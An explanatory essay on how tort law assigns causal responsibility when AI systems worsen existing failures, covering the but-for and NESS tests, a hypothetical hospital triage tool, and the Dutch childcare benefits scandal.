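# Assigning causal responsibility to AI systems that worsen existing failures

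## What it means for AI to worsen an existing failure

Many of the harms that people blame on AI systems start with a problem the AI did not create. A chatbot user may already have been ill, a company may have left a flaw in its software for ten years before an AI tool found it, or a driver may have been reading a text message when the car's driver-assistance software failed to brake for a stopped lorry. An AI system amplifies such a problem when it makes the resulting harm larger, earlier, more likely or more widespread. Amplification raises the old legal question of when contributing to a harm that was already developing counts as causing it, and who then pays.

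To say that an AI amplified a failure, we have to compare what happened with a baseline, the situation without the AI's contribution. The baseline usually has dangers of its own, and people can disagree about what belongs in it. When the driver-assistance software failed to brake for the lorry, the outcome was worse than it would have been with working software, but it may have been no worse than in a car without the software, unless the driver looked away because the software was on.

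### Four patterns

The simplest pattern is aggravation, in which a later cause makes an existing injury or condition worse. For example, a man with an infected cut on his finger follows a symptom-checking app's advice to wait, and three days later a surgeon has to remove the finger.

An AI system accelerates a failure when it makes the same amount of harm happen sooner. For example, thieves who would have found an old flaw in a company's billing software in November might find it in March with an AI tool. A small change in the facts can turn acceleration into creating a harm. If the company had planned to replace the software in June, the theft would not have happened without the tool.

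Overdetermination means that more causes were present than were needed to produce the harm, so removing one would not have prevented it. For example, a doctor prescribes a lethal dose of one drug, an AI dosing system working from the wrong body weight adds a lethal dose of another, and the two drugs together kill the patient. Lawyers usually illustrate this with two fires that merge and burn down a house, where either fire alone would have been enough. Concluding that neither fire caused the loss would be absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* records that courts uniformly refuse to do so.

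An AI system can also make one of several contributions that together cross a threshold. Suppose an emergency telephone line fails above 1,000 calls an hour. In one hour the public makes 700 calls, a faulty network of burglar alarms adds 200, and an AI assistant that dials by mistake adds another 200. The line fails at 1,100 calls, but it would have held if either malfunction had not occurred. If a third malfunction adds 200 more calls, any two of the three are enough to bring the line down and no single one is necessary, so the case is now a kind of overdetermination. Courts impose liability in such cases too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Otherwise the people behind each malfunction could all escape liability by pointing to the other two.

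### Factual cause and scope of liability

Most claims over such harms fall under tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from those who wronged them. The claimant usually alleges negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. US and English courts divide the causal part of a negligence claim in two.

Courts begin with factual cause, which means deciding whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. They usually apply the but-for test, considering whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. Where that gives odd answers, as when two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed the house, courts and scholars use the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, or the looser ideas of substantial factor and material contribution.

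Every harm has too many factual causes for all of them to carry liability. *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, from Open Casebook's free US law-school casebook, describes a careless driver who backs into a parked Porsche. The owner, a trauma surgeon, has to wait for a taxi, and a patient dies under the care of a less experienced intern. The collision may well be a factual cause of the death, but few people would hold the driver liable for it.

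Courts cut such chains short by limiting which consequences of a factual cause a defendant is liable for. This limit is called scope of liability, though many judges still use the older names, proximate cause and legal cause. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, which summarise US common law and often guide judges. Its third Restatement of Torts limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Careless parking is wrongful because it can dent cars and hurt bystanders, so under this rule the driver is not liable for delayed surgery across town.

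English courts rely on foreseeability instead. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a hypothetical household robot that has never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests but injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can find. The manufacturer might argue that no one could have foreseen the injury, but even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. It is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home with an infant in it might hurt the infant in some way.

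Lawyers dispute whether this second stage concerns causation at all. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of another US casebook, treats factual cause as a descriptive question and proximate cause as a normative question about where liability ought to stop. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, agrees and quotes a standard textbook that takes the same view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists instead regard both stages as matters of causal fact. Either way, a developer can admit that its AI system was a factual cause of an injury and still have a complete defence.

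### Cause, fault and damages

"Responsible" is ambiguous in these arguments. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses: causal responsibility, the responsibility that comes with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. On its account, something is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even if there were many others that mattered more. This standard can be low because the other conditions of liability exclude many of the causes that meet it.

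One of those conditions is fault. If the robot's manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, it did not breach its duty of care, so a negligence claim fails even if the causal link is clear.

Carelessness may also turn out not to have caused the harm. In *Garrison v. Deschutes County* (Supreme Court of Oregon, 2002), a man fell down a 14.5-foot drop at a waste station while getting off the back of his truck. He and his wife sued the county, partly for not putting up a warning sign. But the couple had testified that they knew about the drop and had talked about the need to be careful. They would have learned nothing new from a sign, so this part of the claim failed on causation, whether or not the county should have put one up.

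Under section 6 of the Restatement, as reproduced in Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, a negligent person is liable for physical harm that the negligence in fact caused and that is within the scope of liability, unless the court finds that the ordinary duty of care does not apply. Even when a person is liable, the damages can depend on what the injured person would have suffered anyway and on who else contributed to the harm.

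Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if the producer was careful, so liability depends more on causation, as Wagner points out. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under a senior judge, published a statement on liability for AI harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the statement's conclusion that strict liability in England typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, which excludes most stand-alone software.

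### Who answers for an AI system

Nobody can sue the AI system itself, because it has no legal personality, the status that allows a company to owe duties and appear in court. Porter and colleagues state that no legal system gives AI this status. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported on a bill to confirm that an AI system is not a person and that nobody can use one as a shield from criminal liability.

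Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes an economic argument on the same side, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability. An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread risky work over many entities that hold hardly any money. If they all ran on one model, a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

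So a claimant has to bring the claim against a human being or an organisation. This could be a developer, who builds the system or part of it, a deployer, who puts it to use, or a user. Often there are too many candidates. The Law Commission describes a medical diagnostic system for which one company develops a general-purpose model, another adapts it to the task, a third prepares the data and a fourth may write the surrounding software, before a healthcare provider gives the finished system to its clinicians. The provider can switch the system off but had little say in its design, while the data company may have influenced the design but has no contact with patients. It is unclear which of these organisations owe the patient a duty of care.

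According to SCL, the Taskforce roughly ranks parties by their exposure to liability. Careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of task-specific applications may often owe duties of care. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed when the harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that others failed to test properly.

A court ultimately has to decide whether a person's conduct caused the harm through the AI system. A patient who blames a developer for poor testing must show that the system contributed to the injury and that proper testing would have prevented that contribution. The second can be harder to prove when nobody knows why the system produced the output it did.

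### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital has a procedure for raising the alarm when a patient on a ward starts to deteriorate. The procedure is unsafe because it misses 10 of every 100 such patients. The hospital then installs an AI triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency, and the number missed rises to 16 of every 100.

This invented case assumes that patients and staffing stay the same, that every missed patient is harmed by late treatment, and that the tool catches nobody whom the old procedure would have missed. The extra 6 misses are therefore 6 people whom the old procedure would have caught, rather than a net figure. The baseline is 10 misses, and the tool harmed 6 patients in every 100.

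Suppose one of the 16 sues. In a civil case, she has to prove that each part of her claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in America. She can easily prove that the tool does harm, but she also has to prove that it harmed her, and the old procedure would have missed 10 of the 16 anyway. The chance that the tool harmed her is therefore 6 in 16, which is less than half. On these figures alone she loses, and so does each of the other 15, even though everyone agrees that the tool harmed 6 of them.

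This problem also arises in court cases about toxic chemicals. The Restatement's commentary, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, distinguishes general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's disease. Researchers can establish general causation by comparing exposed and unexposed groups, but their figures do not show which members of the exposed group fell ill because of the exposure. The hospital's figures have the same limit, so a patient needs further evidence, perhaps from her own records, to distinguish her case from the others.

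It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, acknowledged that the need to prove causation might leave a gap in liability for AI. The Law Gazette reported his view that the gap is more theoretical than real, because judges have resolved hard cases before, such as claims over mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. But the statement notes that English courts do not appear to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet, so his view relies on analogy with other kinds of cases.

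### Three uses of a causal judgment

The 16 patients are a problem for a court because a judge in a liability case decides who bears the cost of one past harm. Making a developer compensate a patient is hard to justify if the tool did not affect that patient's outcome.

Even within tort law, some legal economists take a different view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they see liability mainly as a way of giving people reasons to prevent harm, so they accept as a cause anything that raised the probability of the harm. By that measure, the tool is a cause in all 16 cases. Those who think tort law exists to correct a wrong between two particular people cannot accept this measure, because they need to know who was in fact wronged.

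Incident reporting has another purpose, which is to help hospitals, companies and regulators learn from a failure before it happens many more times. Porter and colleagues describe tracing causes as central to both investigating incidents and reducing future risk. A nurse who notices that the tool has ranked a visibly sick patient last has something worth reporting, even if the old procedure would have missed the same patient. If the hospital accepted only reports that met the courtroom standard, and staff had only the ward's overall figures, it would accept none, because none of the 16 cases meets that standard.

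Wagner distinguishes the backward-looking question of whether an act caused a given harm from the forward-looking question of how probable it is that acts of this type will cause harm of this type. Risk assessment addresses the forward-looking question. Someone deciding whether the ward should keep the tool is asking that question too, and doesn't need to identify which patients the tool harmed. The relevant figure is the marginal risk, the risk that the tool adds to the risk that exists without it, which here is 6 more misses in every 100. This figure depends on the ward's old procedure as well as on the tool. In a hospital whose old procedure missed 25 in every 100, the same tool would be an improvement if it still missed 16.

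## The but-for test: would the harm have happened without the AI?

When one of the hospital's patients sues, the court has to work out what would have happened to her if somebody had behaved differently. American judges often start from the but-for test in section 26 of the third Restatement of Torts (reproduced by Open Casebook). Under this test, a person's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

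A defendant's conduct need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. According to the commentary in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, the other causes may be innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. They do not matter if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. At this stage, it does not help a developer to point out that the user was already ill or that the driver was reading a text message.

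The High Court of Australia decided a case of this kind in *March v Stramare* (1991). A man delivering vegetables at one in the morning parked his truck along the centre line of a six-lane road with its hazard lights on. A drunk, speeding driver ran into the back of it. All five judges agreed that the parking and the drunkenness were both causes of the driver's injuries.

### The four steps

*Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) breaks the test into four steps. The court identifies the injury, then the conduct the claimant says was negligent. Next, it imagines that the defendant had behaved just well enough not to be negligent, with nothing else changed. Finally, it decides whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury in that case.

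Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to catch dangerous combinations of drugs. The developer carelessly left one drug out of the system's data, and a patient who takes that drug with another suffers kidney failure. The developer's negligence was leaving out the drug, not selling the system, so the court imagines the same system with the drug included and everything else unchanged. The corrected system would have shown an alert, but if this pharmacist dismissed every alert without reading it, the patient would probably have suffered kidney failure anyway, and her claim against the developer fails.

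The imagined correction must be small. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers what would have happened if he had been driving at a safe speed, not if he had been absent from the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that it is not enough for a motorist to have injured someone while driving negligently; her negligence must have caused the injury.

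### A negligent hospital that did not have to pay

On the morning of New Year's Day 1966, three night watchmen went to a London hospital and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking tea at about five o'clock. The doctor on duty did not examine them, but told the nurse by telephone that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued.

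In *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, the judge held that the hospital had been negligent but was not liable. Barnett had drunk tea containing arsenic, and even if the doctor had admitted him, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time. This assumes that the doctor would not have known about the arsenic when he admitted Barnett.

The same reasoning would protect the developer of a triage tool that carelessly ranks a dying patient last, if prompt treatment could not have saved her. Barnett's widow was claiming for his death, and her claim failed because good care would not have prevented it. This can seem too generous to the hospital, which behaved just as badly as it would have if he had been curable.

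### Choosing the baseline

The triage tool described earlier missed 16 of every 100 deteriorating patients, compared with 10 under the hospital's old procedure. Suppose the tool has a fault, that it would miss only 4 without the fault, and that a ward with neither the tool nor the procedure would miss 40. Suppose also that whenever one system misses a patient, every worse system would miss that patient too.

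| Baseline | Patients missed per 100 | Effect of the faulty tool |
|---|---|---|
| No tool and no procedure | 40 | 24 fewer missed |
| The old procedure | 10 | 6 more missed |
| The same tool without the fault | 4 | 12 more missed |

Depending on the baseline, the tool rescued 24 patients, harmed 6, or harmed 12. The choice of baseline can also decide a lawsuit. If one of the 16 patients argues that the hospital should have kept its old procedure, the chance that the tool harmed her is 6 in 16, and she still loses. If she complains about the fault instead, the chance that it harmed her is 12 in 16, and she wins on these figures alone.

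Under Robertson's rule, the baseline is whatever would have happened without the particular wrong, and this determines which row the court should use. If the developer carelessly left the fault in the software, the baseline is the tool without the fault. A product-defect claim works the same way, since the claimant has to show that the defect caused the harm.

If the hospital's mistake was to switch to the tool without a trial, the baseline is what a careful hospital would have done. It would probably have kept the old procedure for a while, but a trial might also have exposed the fault and led the developer to repair it. No AI at all is the right baseline only if using AI for the task was wrong, for instance because the hospital had promised that a nurse would assess every patient. Even then, the court has to consider how many patients the nurses would have missed.

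A developer may prefer the top row and argue that its tool saved 24 people. That might help show that releasing the tool was reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint of a patient whose condition the tool would have caught without the fault.

The claimant therefore has some control over the baseline, because she chooses which wrong to allege. Alleging a fault in the software gives her better odds, but she has to find the fault first, and even the developer may not fully understand the software. It is much easier to prove that the hospital never ran a trial.

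Texas courts are strict with claimants who were already in danger. CaseMine's *But-For Causation and Expert Proof in Catastrophic Flooding* summarises a Texas Supreme Court decision about people who blamed a neighbouring company, Tenaris, for flood damage in a historic storm. The court treated the storm as the default cause and required reliable evidence that the claimants' own damage would not have happened without Tenaris's wrongdoing. It gave judgment for Tenaris. On this approach, proving that a neighbour added water to the flood would not help a homeowner if the storm alone would have filled her house to the same height.

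### Describing the harm

The result of the test also depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. If the harm in a murder case were "a death", no murderer would be a but-for cause, since every victim would have died eventually. A description can also be too specific. If the harm in *Barnett* were "the death of a man whom no doctor had examined", the hospital's refusal to examine him would automatically be a cause, even though he would have died at the same moment in a hospital bed.

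A sensible description of the harm includes whatever makes the person worse off, such as the date of a death or the severity of an injury, and leaves out details that nobody would compensate. If treatment would have kept Barnett alive for another week, the refusal to treat him would have been a but-for cause of his death on that day. His widow could then have recovered damages, but only for the lost week.

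The but-for test works well when an AI makes an existing injury worse. Suppose a man with an infected finger loses it after following bad advice from a symptom-checking app. With good advice, he would still have had a sore finger for a few days, but he would have kept it. The app is therefore a but-for cause of the additional harm, though not of the infection, and the fact that he was already injured doesn't weaken that conclusion.

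The test works in the same way when an AI only makes a harm happen sooner, as long as the description of the harm includes its date. The thieves who used an AI tool to find a flaw in March would otherwise have found it in November. They would have robbed the company without the tool, but not in March, so the tool is a but-for cause of the March robbery. If the loss would have been the same size in November, the company lost eight months' use of the money because of the tool.

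### Where the test fails

The but-for test fails when the harm is overdetermined. If a doctor and an AI dosing system each supply a lethal dose, the patient would still have died had only one of them made the mistake, so by this test neither caused his death.

Redescribing the harm does not fix the test, because it can turn almost anything into a cause. "Death from two drugs" would not have happened without both drugs, but describing Barnett's death as the death of an unexamined man would make the failure to examine him a cause in the same way.

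The problem also arises when two people each fail to do something. Robertson discusses *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case in which a company rented out a car with no brakes to a driver who ran into someone without trying to brake. Neither working brakes nor an attempt to brake would have prevented the collision on its own. The victim sued only the rental company and lost, on reasoning that would have cleared the driver too.

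The pharmacy example has the same structure. The developer can argue that the pharmacist would have ignored an alert, and the pharmacist can reply that there was no alert. This could become a common defence, because organisations often rely on a person to check an AI system's output, and both the person and the system can fail in the same case.

William Prosser, a prominent American tort scholar, thought the Alabama decision was badly wrong. He suggested holding each party liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other, but Robertson found little support for this among scholars and even less among judges. The NESS test is the better-known solution.

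### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums in childcare benefit. The office also used a self-learning computer model to choose which applications to check, but according to the official inquiries, the affair was more complicated than a scandal about an algorithm.

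In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a junior finance minister explained to parliament how the model worked. Staff built it in 2013 from examples of correct and incorrect applications and later retrained it, partly on the results of checks it had prompted. Every month it gave each pending claim for childcare or rent benefit a risk score between 0 and 1, and more than 90% scored below 0.2.

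The claims with the highest scores went to caseworkers, who did not know the score or why the claim had been selected. They decided by hand whether the applicant met the legal conditions, and the model itself never cut anyone's benefit. During the review, the office held back new payments, sometimes for months.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The office had dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018, when it no longer helped predict errors.

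The authority also found discrimination that did not involve the model. Staff looking for organised fraud ran searches on applicants' nationality, and in two investigations they requested data on everyone of a particular nationality.

The repayment rules were older than the model. *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces them to a 2005 law. The government's legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the office had to run like a machine to handle so many payments.

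A parent who made a small mistake could lose the whole benefit for a long period under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach. The committee concluded that the law did not strictly require this approach, but the courts upheld it until October 2019. In a speech presenting the results of a second inquiry, van Nispen (2024) likewise blamed the missing hardship clause and an article of the law that parliament had left unclear.

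### Who would the Dutch office have spared without the model?

No inquiry set out to answer this question, and the answer again depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, the model selects a mother in 2016. A caseworker finds that she has not paid a small part of her own contribution to the childcare fees, stops her benefit and demands repayment, as the rules then allowed.

Without the model or another check in its place, she would have received her money that month. She might have had to repay it, because the office could still check her claim after the end of the year. By then she would have owed more, and the ministry said it checked early partly to prevent large repayments. If a later check would have caught a parent anyway, the model may have reduced the harm.

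It is more realistic to assume the office would have chosen people some other way. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the number of monthly checks depended on how many staff were available. Without the model, the same caseworkers could have checked other families under the same harsh rules. The mother in our example would probably have escaped, and somebody else would have taken her place.

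The model could be a but-for cause of the harm to a particular family while adding little to the total number of families harmed, which is a question of marginal risk. The total might still have been higher with the model if it was better than other methods at finding families who had broken a rule.

The best evidence is *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), for which benefits staff reviewed 2,400 files under the supervision of two outside professors. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications in all, and caseworkers had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, the compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. Some of the 5,500 may have been harmed through other checks, so this figure does not show how many people the model harmed.

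The reviewers found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's selections more harshly than applications the office had chosen in other ways. Among childcare applicants, 146 of the 500 in the model's group were recognised victims, as were 145 of the 500 in the comparison group. This fits the view that the rules caused most of the harm once a check began.

The comparison has serious limits, though. The sample contained equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits in each group, so it cannot show whether people the model selected lost their benefits more often. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledged that the childcare comparison group consisted of people with high benefits and that the office had picked them partly with data prepared for the model.

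The groups also differed in one way that could have mattered later. Caseworkers marked 233 of 600 childcare applicants in the model's group for manual checks of all future changes, compared with 186 of 600 in the other group, but they seldom asked the applicants they had marked for new evidence.

Some victims would have been harmed even without the model. The scandal first came to light through a few hundred families whose benefits the office had stopped in a fraud investigation. Such investigations usually targeted childcare organisations and began with tips from bodies such as the police. However, the ministry admitted in 2022 that the model's risk scores had also reached fraud investigators, so the model's role here is not entirely clear.

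Suppose the mother is not Dutch and complains specifically about the nationality indicator. The baseline is then the same model without that indicator, and her claim becomes harder to prove. The ministry concluded in a 2022 analysis that a selected person who had scored differently on one characteristic would probably still have been in the highest risk group, because their other characteristics also raised their score.

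The ministry's argument is weaker than it seems. Another indicator, meant to show how long a person had lived in the Netherlands, also carried information about nationality, so a fair comparison would remove both. The same reasoning also applies to every other characteristic. If a low-income single mother without Dutch nationality scores far above the cut-off, she may stay above it if we remove any one of these facts. Her selection is then overdetermined within a single risk score, because the facts together explain it but none of them is a but-for cause.

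The data protection authority did not have to solve this problem, because the unlawful data processing was itself the offence. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million, as reported in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

The result is clearer if we keep the model and change the rules. With a hardship clause and repayments in proportion to the mistake, our mother would have faced a delay, some paperwork and a small bill. The delay could still have hurt a family with little money, but a minor error would have ruined almost nobody. So the strict rules were a but-for cause of the worst harm in nearly every case, while the model was a but-for cause only for people the office would otherwise have left alone. For those people, both were causes, and the but-for test does not rank them.

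Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation rather than machine learning. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their reported fortnightly earnings as evidence of a debt, so people with irregular work were billed for money they did not owe. The but-for question is easier to answer for Robodebt because its faulty calculation created those debts, whereas the Dutch model only selected people for checks.

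## The NESS test: was the AI a needed part of a sufficient set of causes?

When a harm had more causes than it needed, the but-for test finds that nobody caused it. The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of existing conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it.

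### Origins and definition

Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the central idea behind the NESS test in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, and the American law professor Richard Wright developed it into the test in 1985. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, traces the idea to the philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Hume argued that people learn general rules, such as that a lit match sets dry straw alight, and apply them to particular events, rather than directly perceiving one event causing another. Mill added that different groups of conditions can each be enough for the same result, sometimes on the same occasion.

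Under Wright's definition, a condition contributed to a result exactly when it belonged to a set of earlier conditions that was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that condition. Every condition in the set must actually have been present, but the set can leave out other conditions that were also present. Suppose a northern fire and a southern fire merge and burn down a house. One set contains the northern fire, the dry timber and the oxygen, but not the southern fire. That set was enough to burn down the house, and would not have been enough without the northern fire, so the northern fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, the southern fire was also a cause.

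If only one sufficient set was present, the NESS test and the but-for test agree.

Robertson thinks sufficiency suits predictions better than judgments about the past. Someone who asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether you would otherwise have stayed asleep, which is a but-for question. This is a fair point about ordinary speech, but it does not help much with the case of two fires, where either fire alone would have done the damage.

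### The two-fires case and section 27

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with a fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that the law treated the railway as a cause even though it was not a but-for cause, since the other fire would have done all the damage anyway. According to Wright, the plaintiff had to prove only that the railway's fire was a material or substantial factor, not that it would have been enough by itself.

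Section 27 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement supplements the but-for test in such cases. If several acts occur, and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause.

The other cause may be innocent, as when lightning disables a hospital's patient monitors at the same moment that a careless software update silences them. Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as following *Anderson* whether or not the other cause was wrongful, so the developer could not avoid liability by blaming the lightning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, Kohn reported that the Institute was considering whether to bar recovery in such cases, since some people thought it unfair to hold a defendant liable for harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. Kohn objected that a nursing home that gave its staff no protective equipment could then avoid liability because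 a brain-injured resident had exposed the same patient to the virus.

Sebok explains in *Damages* that section 27 leaves it to section 12 of the Restatement's volume on remedies to determine how much each defendant pays.

The wording of section 27 covers only acts that would each have been enough alone, but comment f extends the rule to sets of causes. In its illustration, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the car rolls over. One person's weight would not have moved it, but the weight of any two would have. Under the comment, each of the three is a factual cause.

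The previous Restatement's narrower rule applied only to forces that were "actively operating". Wright criticised it with the example of a chain that can hold 200 pounds. Bob lets the chain rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol hangs 220 pounds from it. The chain breaks at the rusty link, but the overload would have broken it even without the rust, and the rust would have made it break even without the overload. Under the old rule, neither would have counted as a cause, because rust is not an active force. An old flaw in a company's software resembles the rust, since it may do no harm for years until somebody attacks it.

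### A missed alert on a short-staffed ward

Suppose a patient on a hospital ward will be harmed if any two of three things go wrong: the ward is short of staff, its procedure for checking patients is faulty, or its AI monitoring system misses an alert. One night all three go wrong, and the patient is harmed.

Under the but-for test, none of the three failures caused the injury. If the AI system had raised the alert, the short staffing and the faulty procedure would still have harmed the patient. The patient would also have been harmed if only the staffing or only the procedure had been corrected.

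To apply the NESS test to the missed alert, we look for a set of causes that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the missed alert.

| Set of failures | Enough to cause the harm? | Still enough without the missed alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alert only | No | No |
| Missed alert and short staffing | Yes | No |
| Missed alert and faulty procedure | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

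The test requires only one sufficient set in which the missed alert is necessary, and there are two. The set in the bottom row is not one of them, because it would have been enough without the missed alert. The missed alert was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so were the short staffing and the faulty procedure. A broken vending machine on the ward would fail the test, because no set of conditions depends on it to produce the harm.

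If the ward had been fully staffed that night, only two failures would have occurred, and each would have been a but-for cause. So under the but-for test, adding a third failure clears the people responsible for the other two, an odd result that the NESS test avoids.

Wright insists that the NESS test, like the but-for test, applies to the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct. A patient who blames careless design therefore still has to show that a carefully built system would have raised the alert.

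### What "sufficient" means

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern objected that the NESS test does not define its most important word, "sufficient". *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adapts an example from Wright in which Paula poisons a cup of tea and Victoria drinks it and dies. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death. But some people may be immune to the poison, and there may be an antidote, so perhaps the set should also include the facts that Victoria was not immune and that nobody gave her the antidote. It is unclear where this list ends.

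Wright later replied that a set is sufficient when it contains every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the harm, so the set needs no conditions beyond those in the law. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes this reply at length.

Nobody can write out such a causal law in full, but courts rarely need one. In a case about a fire, for example, the parties will not argue about whether oxygen was present. The objection is stronger when people disagree about the causal law itself. Doctors know roughly how much of a poison will kill an adult, but nobody has a comparable rule for how a chatbot's replies will affect an unwell user.

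### When one cause acts first

Now suppose that Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison can work. Lawyers and philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces the harm before another can. The shot, not the poison, killed Victoria, although she would have died without the shot. But the poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set, so the NESS test seems to count Paula as a cause of the death.

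Wright replies that the set must also include the fact that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect, but she was not. Halpern finds this unsatisfactory. Once Victoria has drunk the tea, she will die whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect, so the extra condition does not make the set any more sufficient.

He proposes a stricter definition, under which a set must remain sufficient when we add any other facts that were true at the time. One such fact is that the poison never took effect. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Sharon did not shoot, Victoria lives, so the poisoning fails the test and the shot passes.

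*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which automated agents run two factories beside a lake that supplies a village with water. One factory makes loudspeakers and the other medicines. The waste from either is enough to make the water untreatable. If the loudspeaker factory starts production a few hours earlier, it alone causes the village to lose its water. If both start at the same time, both are causes.

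A few hours can therefore decide whether the medicine factory's owner caused anything, so accurate time records are important. Kohn suggests that one reason few modern courts apply *Anderson* is that modern forensic methods seldom show that two causes were truly simultaneous.

### Very small contributions

In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (New York, 1904), 26 mill owners each released too little sewage into a creek to make a noticeable difference, but the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. Robertson explains that the court imposed liability by treating the owners as if they had acted together. The NESS test gives the same result without this fiction, because each mill's sewage was a needed part of some combination that was enough to cause the harm.

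This reasoning can count even very small contributions as causes. Suppose the emergency telephone line that fails above 1,000 calls an hour receives 700 calls from the public, 400 from faulty burglar alarms, and 3 that an AI assistant dials by mistake, all within an hour. The line would have failed without the assistant's calls. But any 998 of the other calls and the assistant's 3 make a set of 1,001, which is enough to bring down the line and would not be enough without the assistant's calls, so those 3 calls pass the test.

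Wright can reply that the test only identifies contributions, and that fault and scope of liability determine who pays. That is a good answer for a developer who took proper care, but less reassuring for a careless one whose product added 3 of the 1,103 calls.

The result also depends on how we divide the same facts into conditions. Suppose we treat each source as a single condition instead of dividing it into calls. The assistant and the public together made 703 calls, and the assistant and the alarms made 403, so neither pair was enough. All three sources together were enough, but so were the public and the alarms without the assistant. No sufficient set needs the assistant, so it no longer qualifies as a cause under the test.

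### Writing the test as equations

A structural causal model makes such choices explicit. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) explains that the modeller represents each relevant fact as a variable and writes an equation for how each variable depends on the others. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

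For the ward, let A be 1 if the AI system missed the alert, S be 1 if the ward was short of staff and P be 1 if the procedure was faulty. Let each be 0 otherwise. The equation for the harm, H, is:

H = 1 if A + S + P ≥ 2, and H = 0 otherwise.

Beckers uses such equations to define a set as sufficient if fixing its members guarantees the harm whatever values the other variables take. If we fix A and S at 1, H is 1 whether P is 0 or 1, so the missed alert and the short staffing are together sufficient. If we fix only S at 1, H can be 0, so the short staffing is not sufficient alone. The missed alert is therefore a needed member of a sufficient set.

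Beckers argues that the structural equations serve the same purpose as Wright's causal laws, but Wright told Beckers that he was sceptical of attempts to define causation this way.

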